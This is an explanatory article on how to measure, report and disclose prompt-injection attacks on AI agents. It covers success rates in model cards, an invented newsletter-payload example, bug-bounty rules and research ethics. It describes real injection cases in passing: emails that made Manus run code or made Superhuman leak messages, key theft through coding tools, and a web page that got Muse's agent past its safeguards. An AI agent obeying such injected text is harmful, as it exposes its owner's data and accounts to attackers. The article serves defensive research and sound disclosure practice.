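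If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, that drop means the failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. A score that rounds to 0.998 requires at least 400 results. With exactly 400, GPT-5.4 would have failed once and GPT-5.5 about 15 times, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance if the results are independent. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, argued that 99.8% was much too high for a realistic test and complained that OpenAI had not described exactly what it was measuring. OpenAI has since published a card for GPT-5.6 with its own section on prompt injection, so the 0.963 describes an older model.

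The card for Opus 5 repeats the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and adds results for newer models. Each of the 129 web environments contained injections from professional attackers, and each model faced ten attempts per environment. The table gives the results for models using extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it acts. "Auto mode" consists of two guards, one that inspects tool results before the model acts on them and one that blocks dangerous tool calls.

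| Model | Attempts, no guards | Environments, no guards | Attempts, auto mode | Environments, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

This table gives a success rate of 0.08% for attacks on Opus 4.8 with guards, while VentureBeat gives 0.5%. Over 1,290 attempts, that is one success instead of about six. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, two months before the one for Opus 5, and the company most likely tested a different set of guards the second time. Both numbers can be correct, but neither is a general success rate for Opus 4.8 "with safeguards".

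The rates in the column without guards don't apply to ordinary users of Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the tests ran, because Cowork always has at least the first kind of guard. But VentureBeat notes that companies building their own products on Anthropic's API get the model without the full set. If one of these companies quoted the rate with guards, that rate would not describe its own product.

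Even after zero successes in 129 environments, up to about 2.3% of similar environments could still be vulnerable, by the rule of three. Kaur also suggests comparing how likely a clean result would be under two different rates. If 1% of environments were vulnerable, zero out of 129 would happen about 27% of the time, and if 0.5% were, about 52% of the time. The result is only about twice as likely under the lower rate, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. By Kaur's formula, it would take 458 clean results to be ten times as likely under the lower rate. Auto mode still had a large effect on Mythos 5, which attackers broke in 71 environments without it and in none with it.

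### Which of these figures can be compared

GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 means a failure rate of 3.7%, and attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.70% of browser attempts without guards. This match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the models are equally robust, because OpenAI used known attacks through connectors, while Anthropic used professional attackers' injections on web pages.

Figures from one company can be just as hard to compare. In an earlier account of Anthropic's browser defences, an automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of cases without guards. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 does not show that the newer model was four times as vulnerable, because the two tests used different attackers and counting methods. The earlier attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and the rate covered only attacks the model encountered. For the later test, Anthropic chose environments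 in which the model always sees the attack.

Rates in the same column of the Opus 5 table are comparable because the models faced the same environments with the same number of attempts. Rates from different cards can also be compared through a model that appears in both. Opus 4.8 scored 31.5% without guards in both the older and newer cards, which suggests that this part of the test did not change. It is therefore reasonable to compare the older card's 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, as quoted by VentureBeat, with the newer card's 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

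The Opus 5 card compares companies using a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes and several developers. The benchmark grew out of the Arena competition and has 28 new scenarios. The organisers selected 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The card's table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
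|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic published these results and its own models rank first, so readers have reason to check whether the comparison favored them. One difference in the set-up works against Anthropic, since it tested Claude without added guards and the other models through their public services, which may have had some. However, the attacks were fixed, and adapting them to each model might change the ranking. Anthropic also warns in the card against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, because that model took part in the competition that supplied the attacks, which makes it look worse.

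The Claude models rank differently on the two tests. Sonnet 5 does slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in the browser test attackers succeeded about 34 times as often per attempt against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 comes second on the benchmark but has almost the worst result in the browser test. A buyer who wants an agent for browsing may therefore need a different row of the same card than one who wants an agent for coding.

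According to VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.6 card, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with guards. Those last two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios for this kind of test in the Opus 5 card. If the earlier test also had 14, the apparent benefit of the guards was a difference of three scenarios, which percentages with decimal places tend to obscure.

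Google and Meta are harder to compare with the others. VentureBeat reports that Google claimed better resistance for Gemini 3 without giving a number, although Google DeepMind had published detailed attack rates for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. For Meta, VentureBeat cites a test of LlamaFirewall, a set of guards that reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. That result is useful for choosing guards, but it doesn't measure how well Meta's models resist attacks.

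### Average rates and worst cases

A developer with results from 129 environments must decide which number to report first. The average over all attempts uses all the data, so it is less affected by chance than any single environment's rate, and a company will usually learn more from it about whether an update helped.

The argument for reporting the worst case is that an attacker doesn't choose environments at random. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 48 of 1,290 attempts (3.7%), all in 11 environments where the success rate was about 44%. An attacker who knows which kind of page works can expect a success rate close to 44%, so the 3.7% average would falsely reassure the agent's owner. In the graphical-interface test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in a single scenario where the success rate was about 7.5%.

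The worst-case success rate tends to rise as a tester includes more scenarios. Suppose 100 scenarios all have a true success rate of 5%, and the tester makes 20 attempts in each. There is an 80% chance that at least one scenario will have an observed success rate of 20% or more. That high rate would be due to chance, and testing more scenarios would make the same model look more vulnerable. To correct for this, the tester can rerun the worst scenario and report only the new attempts. A single badly designed scenario can also determine the worst-case rate.

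Developers sometimes report success rates differently even within one document. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports a worst-case figure for jailbreaks but a single overall score for prompt injection. Anthropic's tables give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Reporting both is better because together they show whether failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. A claim about security should lead with the share of scenarios, state the number of attempts behind it, and give the share of successful attempts alongside it.

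Researchers who test several models face a similar choice between naming only the most vulnerable one and reporting results for all of them. People who use the most vulnerable model need a warning, and they may miss its result in a long table of low rates. Public attention may also lead the vendor to fix the problem sooner.

Readers tend to take the most vulnerable model as representative, so researchers can make almost any attack look powerful by including one weak model. Saban found this bias in headline rates for computer-using agents. The model with the highest measured rate is also likely to rank first partly by chance, especially if the attack was tried only a few times on each model.

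Reporting every model takes only a few more lines, so there is little excuse for leaving any out. The headline can still name the most vulnerable model if it includes the number tested. "Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable of 13 models" is a useful warning for that model's users and doesn't imply that the other 12 did as badly. Adding the lowest rate, 0.5%, would show the spread.

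### Correcting a headline

In an invented example, researchers test the newsletter payload and publish the headline "Our injection hijacks leading AI agents 90% of the time". The headline leaves out four facts that are in their records.

- The 90% comes from one older model, which can be called Model A.
- The payload only asked the assistant to put the newsletter first in the summary.
- The researchers made ten tries in each of 50 inboxes and counted an inbox as a success if any try worked. That happened in 45 inboxes.
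- They also tested three newer models. These refused the injected request in every try, and the researchers left them out.

The 90% figure comes from real results (45 out of 50), but the headline overgeneralises by calling one older model "leading AI agents" and reports selectively by leaving out three models. It also omits that the goal was harmless, when most readers will imagine a hijacked agent stealing passwords. Finally, readers will take "90% of the time" to refer to single tries, but only 110 of the 500 tries on Model A succeeded, or 22%.

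It would be no better to average the four models and announce a rate of 22.5%, which describes none of them. An accurate headline is "Hidden text in an email reordered summaries on one of four AI models". The first paragraph of the article could then read:

> We planted an instruction in a newsletter asking an AI assistant to list that newsletter first. On Model A, an older model, it worked in 22% of single tries. With ten tries per inbox, it worked at least once in 45 of 50 test inboxes. It never worked on three newer models. We did not test harmful requests.

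This version is less exciting, but people who use Model A learn something they can act on, and another team knows roughly what to expect if it repeats the test. The team needs more detail to repeat it properly, so the next table lists what to report, with invented entries for this case.

| Report | Entry for the newsletter test |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The full version identifier of each of the four models, and how the researchers accessed it |
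| Date | All runs between 3 and 7 March |
| Settings | Temperature 1, the complete system prompt, the list of tools, extended thinking off |
| Guards | None added; the vendors' services may have had their own |
| Goal | Newsletter listed first; harmless; the attacker controls one email and knows the owner's name |
| Attempts | 10 tries in each of 50 inboxes per model, with rates per try and per inbox |
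| Search effort | 30 drafts over two days, all on Model A, using 20 separate practice inboxes |
| Judge | A program that reads the first item in the summary; a person checked 100 results and found no errors |
| Failures | 390 of 500 tries on Model A, all 1,500 tries on the other models, and 29 discarded drafts |
| Uncertainty | Model A: 79% to 96% of inboxes; each of the others: up to 5.8% of inboxes |

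The ranges in the last row are 95% intervals that count each inbox as one independent trial, because tries in the same inbox tend to have the same result. If the newsletter sometimes comes first without any payload, researchers should report how often this happens as a baseline alongside the judge's results. Researchers who use a language model as the judge should also report its snapshot and instructions, and Evertz and colleagues recommend having people check enough of its verdicts to estimate its error rate.

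The entry for search effort affects how to interpret the three failures, because the researchers wrote all 30 drafts for Model A and sent the winning draft to the other models unchanged. Their results show only that this payload did not transfer to three newer models. A second headline claiming that "newer AI models are immune to email hijacking" would be as misleading as the first.

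## Publishing, withholding and disclosing attacks

The list of what to report for the newsletter test leaves out the payload itself. Another team would want it more than anything else on the list, and so would anyone hoping to hijack assistants. Researchers can safely print a payload that only reorders a summary. If it makes an assistant forward security codes to a stranger, they have to weigh three claims:

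1. Other people can check a result only if they have the materials.
2. Someone can misuse a working payload.
3. Developers may train their models against a published payload, and then nobody can repeat the original result.

Each of these three claims is only partly true. If all three were fully true, nobody could check a result without the payload, and publishing the payload would be dangerous and might also make the result impossible to check.

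### How far the three claims hold

A second team can test a claim such as "some email can make this assistant forward a code" by writing its own email. If that email fails, though, the team can't tell whether the claim was false or its own attack was weaker. Nobody can test a claim about a particular payload without its text. If a researcher withholds the text, readers have to take the result on trust. Even an honest researcher could report a wrong result, because the judge may have made mistakes that readers with the payload and the responses could have caught.

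For the second claim, the harm that matters is what publication adds. Attackers may already know the method. Dziemian and colleagues note that two of the three most successful types of framing in the Arena were forms of social engineering that earlier work had discussed widely, so one more example of these would teach attackers little. But publishing a finished attack saves its next user most of the work. Even the most successful type of framing worked in only 4.3% of attempts, whereas finished attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 are the hardest case, because they transferred so well to other models that they are the most interesting to study and also the most useful to attackers.

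As for the third claim, users benefit if developers train against a published payload and the training works. Withholding the payload wouldn't keep the result reproducible for long, because vendors replace their models anyway, and a developer who receives a payload privately can train on it just as well. Anyone who keeps an open model's files can still repeat the attack. Narrow training is a bigger worry, because a model can seem fixed when the old payload fails, even if rewordings of it still work.

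### What an outsider can verify

Researchers can also choose something between printing every payload and printing none.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment without payloads | The scenarios, the judge and the outsider's own attacks | How well the original payloads worked |
| Payload with a harmless goal | Whether the framing gets the model to obey an outsider | Whether the harmful goal worked too |
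| Access on request | Potentially everything, if the holder agrees | Everything, if the holder refuses |
| Sharing with developers and government institutes | Only what the recipients publish | The payloads, and the recipients' independence |
| Delayed release | The payloads, and the result if the snapshot still exists | Everything until the release date |

CAISI released its improved version of AgentDojo as open source, including the new injection tasks. Its announcement covers the test bed but not the attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. An outsider can therefore run the same kind of test but can't check the 81% directly. A 70% success rate with the outsider's own attack would make the published figure much more believable, but a 15% rate would be only weak evidence against it, since the outsider may just be worse at writing attacks.

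Replacing an attack's harmful goal with a harmless one gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can keep the framing and put a harmful goal back in. The largest group of near-identical attacks in the Arena covered 21 scenarios, so one framing can evidently work with many different goals. A harmless goal is still worth using because it protects the people around the experiment if something goes wrong.

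When attacks are available only on request, whoever holds them has to decide who gets access. The holder might refuse a critic or approve an attacker who has a university email address. The holder could instead run the attacks on the applicant's model and return only the scores. This keeps the payloads private, but the applicant can't check whether the attacks are any good or whether the judge scored them correctly.

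Google's bug-bounty program pays outsiders for reporting security faults. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, but no sooner than 30 days after the repair and seven days after the reward. Researchers will be able to remove their names and propose edits. The announcement doesn't specify whether this policy covers Google's separate AI program. Starting the delay at the repair also requires agreement on when a fault has been repaired.

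Researchers who delay releasing a payload can immediately publish its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that would change if even one character were different. Once the payload is released, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the researchers had at the time, but not that it ever worked.

### Who received what from the Arena

The Arena's organisers combined several of these arrangements. They published the evaluation kit without the attacks, so anybody can try their own attacks on any model. They published 95 of the 2,679 successful attacks (3.5%) and offer to run the full set on request. The competition's partner laboratories received all the attacks on their own models and on the open models, and the British and American government institutes received the full set. To prevent misuse, the organisers described the reusable templates only in outline,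 though their paper prints short examples of the three most successful types of framing.

Qwen's files remain available, so the public can keep using the 95 attacks to check that the judges scored real successes on it. The organisers chose these attacks because they had failed on every closed model, so the public can't use them to check the paper's most interesting claims: that attacks on strong models transfer better than attacks on weak ones, and that attackers succeeded only 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5.

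This selection reduced the danger but did not remove it. The organisers ran each attack only once per model, so some of the 95 may occasionally work on closed models. The attacks did work on Qwen, and nobody can update copies already downloaded. People who run Qwen therefore bear most of the risk from the release, although it benefits all researchers.

Each partner laboratory can rerun the attacks on its own models, but it can't check a competitor's result. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the collaborators, but doesn't make clear whether Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack, received data. Sharing the attacks could also distort later comparisons, because a laboratory that trains on those it receives will probably do better on the stored set even if its models become no harder to hijack in other ways. The organisers hope to hold a competition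 with new scenarios about every quarter, which would reduce this problem.

The two government institutes can check everything, but they aren't independent of the project. The UK AI Security Institute helped pay for the competition, both institutes gave feedback on the scenarios and scoring, and staff from both are among the paper's authors. CAISI intends to use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own tests, which is different from auditing the published results. The organisers could easily get an independent check by giving the full set to a university group that had no part in the competition and letting it publish its findings.

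### Coordinated disclosure

The standard procedure for dangerous findings in computer security is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a fault privately to whoever can repair it, allows time for the repair and then publishes. Anthropic (2026) follows this procedure with the faults that Claude finds in open-source software. Outside security firms help to sort the findings, and the software's maintainers receive the private reports.

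A 2026 report on Manus, an agent that can connect to its owner's email, followed the same course. Researchers at the company Salt Labs found that an email could make Manus run code its owner had never asked for. They reported the fault through Meta's bug-bounty program and, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, said it had since been fixed. Manus warned its owner about the email, but only after the code had run, so the attack would have failed the Arena's concealment test.

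The disclosure procedure depends on having somewhere to send the report. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier Manus finding from June 2025, which the researcher sent to the customer-support address, the only channel they could find.

Companies do not always publish the attacks that researchers report to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal access keys through coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. All three companies paid him, but none published a security advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Security teams use software that looks for CVEs, so a team running an old version of one of these tools might never learn about the problem. Anthropic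 rated the fault critical, at 9.4, and paid $100 for it. It also added to the security advice in its documentation, but existing users would see the change only if they reread it.

### When is a prompt injection fixed?

A patch can usually remove an ordinary software fault by correcting particular lines of code. With a prompt injection, "fixed" could mean that the original payload no longer works, that similar payloads no longer work, or that no payload can cause the damage.

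eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* covers a recent example. Meta paid $90,000 for a web page that persuaded its Muse agent to take actions that safeguards should have blocked. The company later reported that its classifiers detected the original attack and 100 variations of it. This is better than testing the original alone. If the variations were a random sample of the rewordings an attacker might try, the rule of three would mean that at most about 3% of rewordings get through. But they are all versions of one technique, so the result says nothing about a different one. Meta published neither an independent check nor a false-positive rate, and a classifier that blocked every web page would also catch all 101. Classifiers are guards, too, so the model behind them may be as easy to persuade as before.

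A repair that limits what the agent can do is easier to verify. Suppose the inbox assistant can send email only to addresses its owner has approved in a separate settings page. No newsletter can then make it email a security code to a stranger. An outsider can test this without any payload by asking the assistant, as its owner, to write to an unapproved address. The owner loses some convenience. This kind of repair also suits coordinated disclosure much better, because the finder can publish the payload afterwards without exposing users of the new version to that particular damage.

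### What the bounty programs accept

Bug-bounty rules determine which injection reports companies will pay for. In their programs, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all look for some harm beyond the model following the injected instructions.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that the new program excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks because Google did not think a reward program was the right way to handle problems with content. However, OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two indirect injections among the examples that qualify: one unlocks somebody's door through Google Home, and the other sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker. The two accounts are consistent if Google pays for injections that cause an action or a leak and excludes those that change only what the model writes,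 such as one that a newsletter uses to put itself first.

Microsoft offers $250 to $30,000 for reports of vulnerabilities in its Copilot services that demonstrably affect security and are at least moderately severe. Its severity guide includes inference manipulation, a category for attacks that change a model's response without changing the model. Microsoft also considers how easy a vulnerability is to exploit, so a low success rate might lower an injection's rating without making it ineligible for a reward.

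Anthropic pays for reports in its general bounty program only if they are detailed enough to reproduce. In May 2026, it closed a separate channel for ordinary vulnerability reports and moved them into this program (Anthropic, 2026). It runs another program for jailbreaks, where it looks for techniques that get past its classifiers whatever the request.

OpenAI (2026) has the most exact rule. Since March 2026 it has accepted reports of injections in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time, making it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programs for particular kinds, such as those involving biological risks.

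### A 50% threshold

A minimum success rate makes sense for a company that has to check each report, but it is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of tries. Suppose a company tries each payload ten times and accepts it if at least five tries succeed. The next table compares the chance of acceptance with the chance that the payload works at least once in 50 newsletters, assuming all tries are independent.

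| True success rate per try | Accepted after ten tries | Works at least once in 50 newsletters |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Almost never | 64% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 40% | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 62% | Almost 100% |
| 60% | 83% | Almost 100% |

The company would nearly always reject the 10% payload, although an attacker with a daily newsletter could expect it to work within two weeks. The company would also reject about one in six payloads that work 60% of the time. More tries would fix the second problem but not the first.

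Chance may also explain some disputes over whether a fault exists. The Next Web reports that GitHub first dismissed Guan's finding as a known issue that it "could not reproduce", then paid him $500. It is unclear why the first check failed, but a company that tries each reported attack only a few times will dismiss many real faults.

The argument for a threshold is that checking reports takes a lot of work and most of them are wrong. Meta's Muse program received more than 630 submissions, of which 64 were valid. Trying each of the invalid ones ten times would take more than 5,600 runs. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives a somewhat better ratio for an earlier period, when about one in six of more than 140 generative AI reports led to a fix. Since then, AI tools have made reports much easier to write. Google now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in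 2023, and their average length has tripled. In October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software because so many automated submissions were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

A company could keep its workload down without a fixed 50% rule by requiring reporters to send logs of every attempt, including failures, and rerunning only the reports whose logs look sound. It could then set the minimum success rate according to the damage an attack would do and the number of attempts an attacker gets. For example, an attack that works 10% of the time could wait if it only reordered a summary, but would be urgent if it emptied a bank account and anyone could try it every day by email.

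### Whose fault is it?

A company that sells an email assistant often buys the model from another company. The model's developer can train it to resist the payload, which may take months but helps every product that uses the new version. The assistant's seller can't retrain the model, but within hours it can stop the assistant from writing to strangers.

PromptArmor, a security company, found that an email could make the assistant Superhuman AI send an attacker the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial and medical ones. PromptArmor reported the flaw to the assistant's vendor, Superhuman, which quickly fixed it. Reporting it to Superhuman was sensible because the assistant's access to the inbox and its ability to send data out made the injection dangerous.

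A finder can learn more about the cause by running the same payload on the model in a neutral test bed such as AgentDojo. If the payload works there too, other products built on the model are probably vulnerable, and the model's developer should also get a report. If it works only in one product, the cause is more likely that product's instructions, tools or message format. Microsoft partly avoids the question of where the fault lies by covering third-party and open-source components included in its service.

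If a payload transfers across models from six developers, telling only one of them leaves the other five companies' users exposed, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a coordination centre that would pass the reports to all affected developers and other parties. For prompt injection, the form would need to include the success rate and the number of tries as well as the product's name.

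### People outside the study

If researchers put the newsletter payload in a real subscriber's inbox, they expose the subscriber and everyone who has written to them. The subscriber's consent isn't enough, because the senders of the other six emails haven't consented.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the ethics of medical and psychological research to computer security through four principles. Respect for persons includes informed consent, and beneficence means weighing likely harms against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of the research, which may include the users of Qwen. Respect for law and the public interest includes being open about methods, so the report supports publication as well as caution. The 2025 rules of USENIX Security, one of the main conferences in the field, likewise required authors to discuss the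 ethics of their work and to share their materials or justify withholding them.

Test accounts avoid most of these problems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI requires researchers to use their own test accounts as victims and forbids tests that could damage real accounts. When testing an agent, the researcher should also own every account it might contact. For example, a payload that asks the assistant to write to all the owner's contacts is safe to test only if those contacts are test accounts too. OpenAI also requires tests involving MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the tool providers' terms.

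A payload on a public web page can hijack any stranger's agent that visits the page, so researchers should restrict access to it or build a private copy of the site, as Zscaler did for its payment test. In one of Guan's attacks, the agent posted the stolen keys in a comment that anyone could read. A tester repeating this attack should use a private project and keys that grant no access.

Even an invited test can reach data that belongs to other people. The $300,000 reported by eWEEK went to a researcher who had found a way into machines that Meta's staff used to try out Muse before its launch. The fault was in a login check and was unrelated to prompt injection, but it gave the researcher access to employees' conversations. Meta's invitation to attack its systems did not mean that each employee had agreed to let a stranger read their messages. A tester who gains this kind of access has already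 shown that the fault exists and has no good reason to read further or keep a copy.

### Protection for outside testers

Even careful testers risk being sued or losing their accounts. A vendor's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and its monitoring may lead to the suspension of a researcher's account halfway through 500 tries. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosure. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which would protect these testers from losing their accounts. Their 2025 paper extended the idea by calling for disclosure programs that cover a broad range of flaws and give testers legal protection.

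Bounty programs provide only part of this because they cover only certain tests. Someone who measures how often weak injections succeed, or checks whether last year's payloads still work, may have nothing to submit that OpenAI would pay for, even though the results could be valuable to users.

Anthropic's bounty rules require testers to open accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the company that hosts the program. This should make it easier to tell testers apart from attackers. But a vendor that can recognise testers could also, deliberately or not, apply different safeguards to their accounts, which could distort a study's results. A study that relies on such accounts should say so and, where the vendor permits it, repeat some of the attempts from an ordinary account.
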